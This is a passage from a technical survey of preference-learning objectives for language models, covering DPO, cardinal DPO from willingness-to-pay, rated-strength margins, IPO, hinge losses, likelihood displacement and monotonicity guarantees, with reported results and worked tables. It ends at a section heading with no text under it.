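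*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar pair of cases to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Choice frequency depends on how easily people can see a difference as well as on how much they care about it, so nearly all labellers can choose the answer without a spelling mistake even if the mistake hardly matters to them. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate the choice frequency for that pair from similar pairs.

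Choice frequency carries some information about importance. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the language model of that name, reports that labellers agreed more often on pairs of clearly different quality. The paper's helpfulness reward model matched the labeller's choice on 81% of pairs graded "significantly better" and 55% of pairs graded "negligibly better / unsure", the lowest grade. But that lowest grade puts small differences and unsure labellers in one category, so some of the correlation comes from the wording of the scale.

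### A proof with two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer who has preferences over whole models. They assume that these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two the developer prefers. A standard result from expected-utility theory then gives a reward function $r$ such that the developer prefers whichever model has the higher value of

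$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

This ranking of models depends only on the ratios between reward gaps, so the data must be enough to infer how large the gap on one prompt is relative to the gap on another.

The theorem concerns records that contain a prompt, two answers and the developer's preference between them. No algorithm that uses only such records can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

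Suppose two models differ on two prompts. On the first, model 1 gives the safe dose and model 2 gives a dangerous one. On the second, model 1 misspells a word that model 2 spells correctly. A developer who cares more about the dose prefers model 1, while one who cares more about spelling prefers model 2. Both developers prefer the safe dose and the correct spelling, so they produce identical records. The algorithm must therefore return the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they don't prefer. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

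The proof assumes labels without noise, so every choice frequency is 0 or 1. If labels were noisy, and one known link applied to every prompt, the two developers would produce different frequencies and the Bradley-Terry model could tell them apart. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the Bradley-Terry model. It shows how much depends on the noise assumption, and the spelling example is a reason to doubt that assumption. (When people have different utilities, noise doesn't solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues note that unless the link is linear, exact choice probabilities can't reliably show which of two answers has the higher average utility.)

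Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether training makes such trade-offs in practice by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise rather than forced trade-offs, but either way the loss contained no information about which examples it was worst to sacrifice.

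### Asking people what they would pay

Their remedy is to ask for cardinal feedback in the form of willingness to pay, the most that a person would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Let $w$ be the stated payment for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The reward model minimises the squared difference between its reward gap and $w$. Substituting the DPO expression for the gap gives a loss that they call cardinal DPO, or CDPO:

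$$\ell_{\text{CDPO}} = \left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_0(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - w\right)^2$$

They prove that with enough payment data covering every prompt and pair of answers, maximising the fitted reward always selects the developer's favourite model.

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For some, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. Labellers said that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time for each example. The published examples look sensible. One labeller valued a proper list of data structures at 6.34 over an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message, and a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" received 0.13. When several people labelled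 the same small set, they agreed about 67% of the time.

The distribution of payments had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model restricts the noise in repeated choices between the same two answers but allows the true gaps to vary in any way from pair to pair. A histogram that pools thousands of different pairs mixes the two kinds of variation.

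Whitfill and Slocum also compared the reward gaps implied by a DPO model and a CDPO model with the payments on held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 56% lower. The payments contain information that the ordinal model lacks, but the test favours CDPO because CDPO trains on that error. Squared error also penalises a model whose gaps are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the spread of Bradley-Terry rewards, but they did this to make the regularisation comparable between the two methods. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled.

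### DPO against CDPO

The first of three training experiments was small enough for labellers to judge whole models. Two models differed on only three prompts, and training set each model's weight in a mixture. If each model always gives its own answer, DPO favours the model that won more of the three comparisons, as in majority voting, and CDPO favours the model with the higher total payment.

Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as correct for both methods. There were about 12 ties, 32 trials that only CDPO got right, and 4 that only DPO got right.

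This is good evidence that payments help, though two details weaken it. The labellers who stated the payments also judged the models, so some may have based their judgments on the sum of their own numbers to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results. Counting wins was right five times out of six.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of the labellers. CDPO trained on the exact difference between two scores, and DPO only on which score was higher. Both started from the same Mistral-7B model and used the UltraFeedback dataset. CDPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two performed about equally on pairs with small score differences, and CDPO's advantage grew as the differences did.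 This is close to a best case for cardinal data, since no human labeller reports preference strength without error. It is also a worst case for ordinal data, because the labels had no noise and DPO therefore had no choice frequencies to learn from.

The third experiment used the real payments. The first five rows give the share of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly, and Arena-Hard measures wins against GPT-4:

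| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did no better than DPO overall but did better on the pairs that people would pay more for, as the theory predicts. It did 11 percentage points worse than DPO on style. Whitfill and Slocum describe DPO's lead on style as wasted effort, which is true if the labellers' payments measure value. A developer whose users mostly want polished prose might disagree.

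The figures are also fragile. Both models performed close to chance on the full set, and Whitfill and Slocum report no standard errors for this experiment. The table uses a regularisation strength of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34%, well below chance. CDPO led on both weighted measures at every setting, but its lead ranged from 2 to 28 points.

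### What a stated payment measures

The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real payments are usually not very different. If labellers exaggerated every payment by the same factor, the ratios between gaps would still be correct. But people might well exaggerate more about a medical error than about a spelling mistake, and then the ratios would be wrong.

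The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. That is reasonable for small sums but not for the cases that motivate the method, since a student with $200 in the bank can't offer $1,000 for the safe dose, however much it matters to them. Dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, corrects for differences in labellers' wealth but also erases any real difference in how much they care.

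Willingness to pay also depends on who is paying. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour would pay more for a competent answer than for a refusal. Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy the developer's preferences, which handles this case if labellers answer on the developer's behalf. But they ask each labeller for the most that the labeller would be happy to spend.

Squared error has assumptions of its own. It fits the average payment, so if 99 people would pay $1 for a correction and one would pay $1,000, the fitted gap is $10.99. Absolute error would fit the median, which is $1. The average is the right choice for a developer who wants the largest total benefit, but that is a moral position, and squared error adopts it as quietly as the sigmoid adopts log-odds. (Gauss's 1823 argument for least squares rests on the same assumption.)

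A more basic doubt is whether choices and payments reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations do, some express weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some express no preference. Few people have considered what a better list of data structures is worth to them, so a labeller may have made up a figure like 6.34 on the spot.

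### Why developers settled on ordinal labels

Researchers had considered cardinal labels long before this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

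They also tested the two kinds of label with a simulated judge that knew the true rewards. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because large variation in the scale of the rewards complicated the regression. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The simulated scores were exact, so human inconsistency can't explain the robot result. That result concerns ease of optimisation and is little evidence of which kind of label better describes what people want.

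Human inconsistency is a problem, though. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people grade most pairs from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. Agreement on the raw grades was 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs with wide or evenly balanced disagreement. Selecting similar grades necessarily raises agreement, so 0.49 better indicates how well people can report strength.

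### Margins from rated strength

Between bare choices and payments lies a compromise that developers tried in 2023 and 2024. Labellers choose an answer and also say roughly how much better it is, and the developer converts that grade into a margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and a second set one third as large. The next table gives the gap that minimises the average loss under the larger margins, if all labellers give a pair the same grade whichever answer they pick:

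| Grade | Margin | Gap if 75% pick A | Gap if 99% pick A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Better | 2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Margins do separate the spelling mistake from the dangerous dose. If labellers grade the first difference as negligible and the second as significant, the score gaps are 4.6 and 7.6. But two spelling corrections together add 9.2, which is still more than the safe dose adds. This result comes from the developers' choice of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the margins, and no labeller said that two spelling corrections should count for more than a safe dose.

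Margins raised accuracy only slightly on Meta's helpfulness test set, from 62.5% without them to 63.0% with the small ones and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs and slightly lowered accuracy on pairs with the lowest grade. They also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, which worried the team because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

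In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) add a margin to DPO. This offset is $\alpha f(s_w - s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They derive the loss from the probability, under a random utility model with Gumbel noise, that the chosen answer's noisy reward exceeds the rejected answer's by more than the offset. To test the method, they steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews and compared how much reward each method achieved for a given departure from the reference model. Across three dataset sizes, the offset version accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the best available combinations of reward and departure.

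Amini and colleagues took their scores from automatic classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, and from human ratings for summaries. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead estimates strength with reward models trained on ordinary comparisons. This brings back the original problem, because their estimates also come from choices.

Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm, making the loss $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. One "much better" vote then counts as much as three "slightly better" votes. If 75 labellers call A much better and 25 call B slightly better, the effective split is 225 to 25 and the gap doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. But if everyone gives a pair the same grade, the weight cancels and the gap doesn't change. The gaps for the spelling mistake and the dangerous dose would both remain at 4.6, although the dose would get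 more weight in training if the model couldn't fit both.

Their comparison is unusually well controlled because they trained every version on the same prompts and answers. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, the scaled loss 92.7%, and a regression on helpfulness ratings 93.0%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss for its own reward models. But RewardBench can't settle the question here, because it tests only which answer ranks higher. A reward model could get every preference strength wrong and still score 100%.

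*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the most common practice is still to reduce graded labels to chosen and rejected.

### Learning strength without asking for a number

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid hand-picked margins by treating the grades as bands on the reward-gap scale and learning the cut-offs between bands along with the rewards. The probability that a labeller gives a grade no higher than $k$ is $\sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$, where $\zeta_k$ is the upper cut-off for that grade. The main version of the method had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of model, training data and benchmark, so it is competitive but not clearly superior.

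When the method's reward model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the two rewards differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Part of that drop may just be a change of scale, because the method penalises large cut-offs, which tends to shrink all the rewards.

The penalty is necessary because, as Afsharrad and colleagues prove, if the model can place every pair in its correct band, the loss keeps falling as the cut-offs and rewards grow without limit. The distance between "better" and "significantly better" therefore depends on how often labellers' grades overlap. That again measures how easily people tell things apart, which was the original problem with choice frequency.

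Kaufmann and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from signals such as how long a labeller takes to answer, since people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. Because some people are slower than others, they rank comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one labeller's answers. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model using only 61% to 83% of the data. But labellers can spot a spelling mistake in a second and may need several minutes to check a dose, so response time would wrongly rank the spelling correction above the dose correction unless the groups also separated easy checks from hard ones. For language models, they used agreement among annotators as the signal, which is choice frequency again.

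In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask a different ordinal question, namely which of two preferences is stronger, even if they concern different prompts. They then use the weaker preference's current gap as the margin for the stronger one. The two-prompt proof doesn't apply here because it allows only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The developer who cares about doses and the developer who cares about spelling would answer the new question differently. A single answer doesn't show whether the dose outweighs two spelling corrections or two hundred, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of this kind are enough to recover the relative sizes of all the gaps.

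Comparing answers across prompts is less useful for this purpose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that such comparisons can make labels more accurate, because the gaps between answers tend to be larger. But when choosing a model, it matters how much the answer to each prompt could improve, not whether a good answer about spelling is better than a mediocre one about medicine, because no model can answer one prompt in place of another.

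Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of selecting the comparisons, using scores that language models had given to UltraFeedback answers. The first, which represented every preference equally, raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 71% to 80%, but its outputs beat plain DPO's only 58% of the time, according to a separate reward model. The second, random pairing, includes strong preferences more often. It left accuracy at 71% but won 62% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the first method learning weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. When GPT-4.1-mini judged preference strength directly, random pairing again won 62% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO with margins taken from the scores. All of these judgments came from language models, so the results don't show whether human labellers can compare the strength of two preferences more consistently than they can grade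 the strength of one.

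## The objective's curve: how much each further gain in preference counts

Payments, grades and margins are ways to measure preferences more accurately. But a developer who knew exactly how often people would choose any answer over any other would still have to decide how much a gain in that frequency is worth, and whether it is worth more at 98% than at 50%.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make this decision an explicit part of the training objective. For one prompt, let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The model $\pi$ should then maximise

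$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the rival answers $y'$, such as an earlier model, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF, and therefore as DPO. This is because the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are then $r(y) - r(y')$, and averaging over the rivals leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant.

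### What a percentage point is worth

Two simple alternatives to the log-odds are the logarithm and the identity, which leaves the probability as it is. The table gives the amount that each curve adds for three improvements in an answer's chance of winning:

| Improvement | Log-odds | Logarithm | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
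| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the log-odds, going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. If people disagree and each percentage is the share who prefer an answer, the one extra person per hundred between 98% and 99% counts about 17 times as much as each of the ten between 50% and 60%. The identity counts every extra person equally. The logarithm gives most weight to improving answers that almost everybody rejects, and there are moral arguments for doing that. It is harder to think of a moral argument for the log-odds, which gives extra weight to gains at both ends.

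The log-odds make more sense if the percentages measure noise. When people share one standard and make random errors of the kind the sigmoid describes, moving from 98% to 99% takes as much real improvement as moving from 50% to 67%. The curve is therefore reasonable for recovering quality from noisy judgments, but much less so for counting how many people prefer something.

Comparison data can't settle which curve is right. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of scoring a model respect the data and nothing else. They impose two requirements. With one prompt, one answer and one rival, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the answer. And the score of a mixture of models, prompts or rivals must be the matching average of the separate scores. They prove that only one family qualifies, namely the average of $h(p)$ for some increasing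 function $h$, which they call the h-win rate. This $h$ does the same job as $\Psi$, and every increasing curve passes. (The averaging requirement is a value judgment too, because it rules out judging a model by its worst prompt.)

Zhang and Ranganath also show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and nothing constrains the language model, all increasing curves have the same optimum, which is to give the best answer to every prompt. The optima differ once a penalty or limited capacity forces the language model to trade one improvement against another.

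### Why a single label has no finite gap

Log-odds have no upper limit, which is a problem when the observed share is 100%. This is normal, because preference datasets usually contain one comparison per pair. Even with three labellers who each pick the better answer 80% of the time, all three will pick it in 51% of cases.

Let $t$ be the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, from the reference model to the trained model. The DPO loss on a single record is $\log(1+e^{-\beta t})$, which keeps falling as $t$ grows and never reaches a minimum. It falls to 0.01 when $\beta t$ reaches 4.6. With $\beta$ at 1, that multiplies the odds by about 100, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, by about $10^{20}$. The regularisation strength $\beta$ therefore affects how far the model moves for a given fall in the loss, but it doesn't provide a stopping point.

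The formula for the best model leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. If $\Delta$ is infinite, the rejected answer gets zero probability for every finite $\beta$, so the penalty in the objective no longer restrains the model.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible answers, a reference model that gave them equal probability, and three recorded preferences (A over B, B over C, and A over C). After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving A, however high they set $\beta$. DPO also pushes an answer that has never won a comparison towards zero probability. Azar and colleagues expect this to be much more common in real data, because with many possible answers and few comparisons, some answers will have lost the only comparison they were in.

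They think RLHF is less exposed because developers regularise its reward model, which therefore tends to underfit. The reward gaps stay finite, and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early. A neural network also shares its weights across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the related point in DPO's defence that real preferences are almost never unanimous, and that the logistic loss then behaves reasonably well.

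### IPO and its fixed target

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is to use the identity for $\Psi$, which cannot exceed 1. They call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Write $p(y \succ \mu)$ for the average chance that $y$ beats a rival from $\mu$. This average now stands where the reward stood in the formula for the best model, so

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_0(y')} = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}$$

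Suppose there are only two answers, $\mu$ gives each half the time, and people prefer $y$ with probability $p$. Against itself an answer wins half the time, so the average for $y$ is $(\tfrac12 + p)/2$ and the average for $y'$ is $(\tfrac12 + 1 - p)/2$. The difference is $(2p-1)/2$, and the best value of $t$ is

$$t^* = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

Training doesn't require an estimate of $p$. Azar and colleagues use each record twice. With the chosen answer listed first, the target for $t$ is $1/\beta$. With the order reversed, the target is 0. Adding the two squared errors and dropping constants gives the IPO loss for one record:

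$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(t - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

If a share $p$ of labellers pick $y$ and the rest pick $y'$, the average of this loss is lowest at exactly $t^*$. A unanimous vote now shifts the odds by a finite amount. If the two responses start at even odds, IPO gives the winner 51% of the probability with $\beta$ at 10, 62% with $\beta$ at 1, and over 99% with $\beta$ at 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in all three cases.

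In units of reward, the gap $\beta t^*$ is simply $p - \tfrac12$, which is the linear link again.

When each pair has one label, every observed share is 100%, so IPO gives every preference the same target gap, $1/(2\beta)$. It therefore also makes an assumption, that the corrected spelling mistake and the corrected painkiller dose should end up ahead by the same amount. DPO at least lets gaps differ according to how easily the model can widen them, although that doesn't measure importance either.

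Equal targets are also inconsistent. In the three-answer example, if A leads B by the target amount and B leads C by the same amount, A must lead C by twice the target, but the target for that pair is the same as for the others. The IPO solution is a compromise, with a lead of two thirds of the target for each neighbouring pair and four thirds for A over C. These leads are proportional to the gaps between the average win rates, which are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 when $\mu$ gives the three answers equally often.

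The derivation has two conditions that real datasets rarely meet. Both answers in a record must be independent draws from the same source, or the loss no longer corresponds to the win-rate objective. The source must also cover every answer that the reference model could give. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the records compare only two of three answers, so the loss fixes the ratio of those two answers' probabilities but the third can have any probability.

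Azar and colleagues also compared IPO and DPO on four answers whose win rates don't fit any Bradley-Terry model. The fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% win rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average log-odds are 0.82 for the fourth answer and 0.60 for the first. The first answer would have to beat the second about 99.6% of the time to reverse that order. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally frequent comparisons also ranks answers by average win rate, which puts the fourth on top. Uneven sampling or unfinished training probably contributed to DPO's result.

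### When a preference counts as satisfied

The logistic loss in DPO and the squared loss in IPO belong to a family that Tang and colleagues borrow from the theory of classification. They replace the logistic function with any convex function of $\beta t$ that slopes downwards at zero. Another member is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\beta t)$, which comes from support vector machines and appears in a method called SLiC. (The original SLiC loss has no reference model, as Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) note in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*. It compares only the trained model's own probabilities for the two answers.)

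These are the reward gaps $\beta t$ at which each loss has its lowest average, for different splits among labellers:

| Share choosing A | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss amounts to majority rule. A 60% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same gap, so the size of the majority is lost.

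Training proceeds one record at a time, so it also matters how hard each record pulls on the model at a given moment. In the next table, a positive number widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and a negative number narrows it:

| Current gap | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.99 | 11 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3 | 0 |
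| 5 | 0.01 | −9 | 0 |

Under the logistic loss, a preference is never fully satisfied, but it has very little effect on training once the model respects it. Under the hinge loss, a preference is satisfied at a gap of 1 and then stops affecting training, which leaves the model's capacity for the other preferences. The squared loss also penalises a gap for being too wide. If the model has learned to prefer the safe dose by a gap of 5, the record of that preference pushes the gap down nine times as hard as a new record pushes a gap of zero up. This keeps the model close to the reference model, but it also weakens the preference for the safe dose, which no labeller asked for.

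Tang and colleagues point out that while the model is still close to the reference, the logistic and squared losses behave more alike than they appear to in the tables. In that region, any smooth loss in the family is approximately a squared loss, with one term that favours the chosen answer and another that penalises movement in either direction. The balance between the terms depends on the loss's curvature at zero, so the same $\beta$ restrains the model more under some losses than others, and DPO's logistic loss needs a higher $\beta$ than the squared loss for the same restraint. The hinge loss is an exception because it is a straight line near zero and has no such penalty.

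Their experiments support this. They trained models to summarise text and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model judge the results. As the models moved away from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell, following a similar curve for every loss. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1 and most of the others with $\beta$ around 10. (Tang and colleagues set the squared loss's target at 1 instead of ½, which only rescales $\beta$.) Peak performance was also similar across losses in a second test, where the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. For average quality, then, tuning $\beta$ mattered more than choosing the loss. But two models can have the same average win rate while satisfying different people on different prompts, which these tests would not detect.

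These losses also restrain the model more narrowly than a KL penalty does, because they limit movement only on the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over the answers the trained model would give. Tang and colleagues found that the two measures moved together when the trained model was close to the reference model, but much less reliably when it was far away.

### What a gap leaves open

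The logistic, squared and hinge losses all depend only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer 20% of the time, the rejected answer 10%, and other answers 70%. After training, the figures are 5%, 0.5% and 94.5%. The loss has fallen because the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have risen from 2 to 10, even though the model now gives the chosen answer only a quarter as often as before.

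Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It can be harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the chosen answer. To see where the probability goes, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained probability. IPO had similar effects, so limiting the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

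The paper's explanation is geometric. A language model chooses its next token by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for each token. A training step moves the context vector towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. With "No" and "Never", the shared negative meaning cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

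The effect also appeared in a more realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs in which the two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as training data, and attributes it partly to how developers build preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, for instance, several language models answer the same prompt, so the chosen and rejected answers are often similar.

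A comparison contains no information about answers outside it, so in one sense a loss that depends only on the gap between the compared answers is faithful to the data. But any probability those answers lose together must go to other answers, and nobody's preferences determine which ones.

### What one more vote guarantees

If someone adds a vote for $y$ over $z$, the trained model should presumably favour $y$ more. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, work out when it does. Let $s$ be the reward gap between $y$ and $z$, and $\ell(s)$ the loss on the new record. They give that record a tiny weight $\varepsilon$ and follow the minimum of the total loss as it moves. To a first approximation, the gap changes by

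$$-\varepsilon\,\ell'(s)\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction at the minimum, and $g$ isn't zero, then $g^{\top} H^{-1} g$ is positive. The gap therefore widens whenever $\ell'(s)$ is negative, that is, whenever a wider gap means a lower loss.

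This is always true of the logistic loss, so DPO has the property, which Bareilles and colleagues call local pairwise monotonicity. The guarantee holds only if training has reached a minimum, which large networks may not do, and if that minimum has no flat directions. It also covers only very small changes to the data. Extending it to larger changes requires convexity, which simple linear models can satisfy but language models do not.

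The theorem does not cover IPO because another vote for $y$ can lower the gap, which matters in practice. This happens when similar records have already pushed the gap above its target. The theorem also excludes the hinge loss, for the more technical reason that it has a corner.

Even for DPO, the result concerns only the lead of $y$ over $z$. Bareilles and colleagues find conditions under which the score or probability of $y$ would rise, but consider them very unlikely to hold for language models. The probability would rise if $y$ gained on every other possible answer, not just on $z$. In their experiments with six Llama models, the scores of chosen and rejected answers could each rise or fall after a training step. They worry that this might give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

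### Whether a low loss means a correct ranking

A developer might not care about the size of the gaps, so long as the model ranks answers correctly. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the usual losses don't guarantee even correct ranking. Their theorem covers models that can rank any single pair correctly but, for some pairs, such as near-synonyms, can only produce scores that are extremely close together.

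The proof uses a dataset with one such pair. A model that scores both answers at zero has a log loss of 0.69. The best available model scores the preferred answer only slightly higher than the other, so its loss is barely lower. But the paper counts a tie as a wrong ranking, so the first model ranks the pair wrongly. Coming close to the lowest attainable loss therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

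The theorem matters only when the lowest attainable loss is high. A wrongly ranked record always has a log loss of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of records are wrongly ranked. Some wrong rankings, such as confusing two near-synonyms, also seldom hurt anybody.

Mohri and Zhong also prove that, as an exception, minimising the DPO loss does lead to a correct ranking if the dataset is finite, its labels never conflict, and the model can separate every pair and scale up its scores without limit. It does so by driving every gap to infinity, which Azar and colleagues consider DPO's main fault. A developer can welcome this growth if they want only the right order and don't need to stay near the reference model.

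For other cases, Mohri and Zhong recommend building a required margin into the loss. They regard IPO as already having one and credit it for IPO's robustness. But their bound for such losses assumes that the loss never rises as the gap grows, and IPO's squared loss does rise. They also argue that losses that climb steeply for misranked pairs work better when a model can produce only limited gaps. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with a margin of 1, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubic version of the hinge loss. Human preference labels are noisy, so accuracy near 100% probably reflects how closely a loss fits the recorded labels, not how well it predicts new judgments.

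A uniform margin would force apart answers that mean the same thing, so they propose one that grows with the semantic distance between the answers. On UltraFeedback, this raised accuracy on clearly different pairs from 76.6% with DPO to 79.0%, and on the most ambiguous pairs from 59% to 70%. But in another test, on 100 pairs of near-identical answers, the new method ended with a gap of about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for DPO. This is odd because the method is intended to stop models from exaggerating differences between synonyms.

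The new margin also rests on the value judgment that a preference should be stronger when the texts differ more. "Take 400 mg" and "take 4,000 mg" are nearly the same text, so a margin based on edit distance would be close to zero, even though a wide gap between them is important.

### Training for win rate directly

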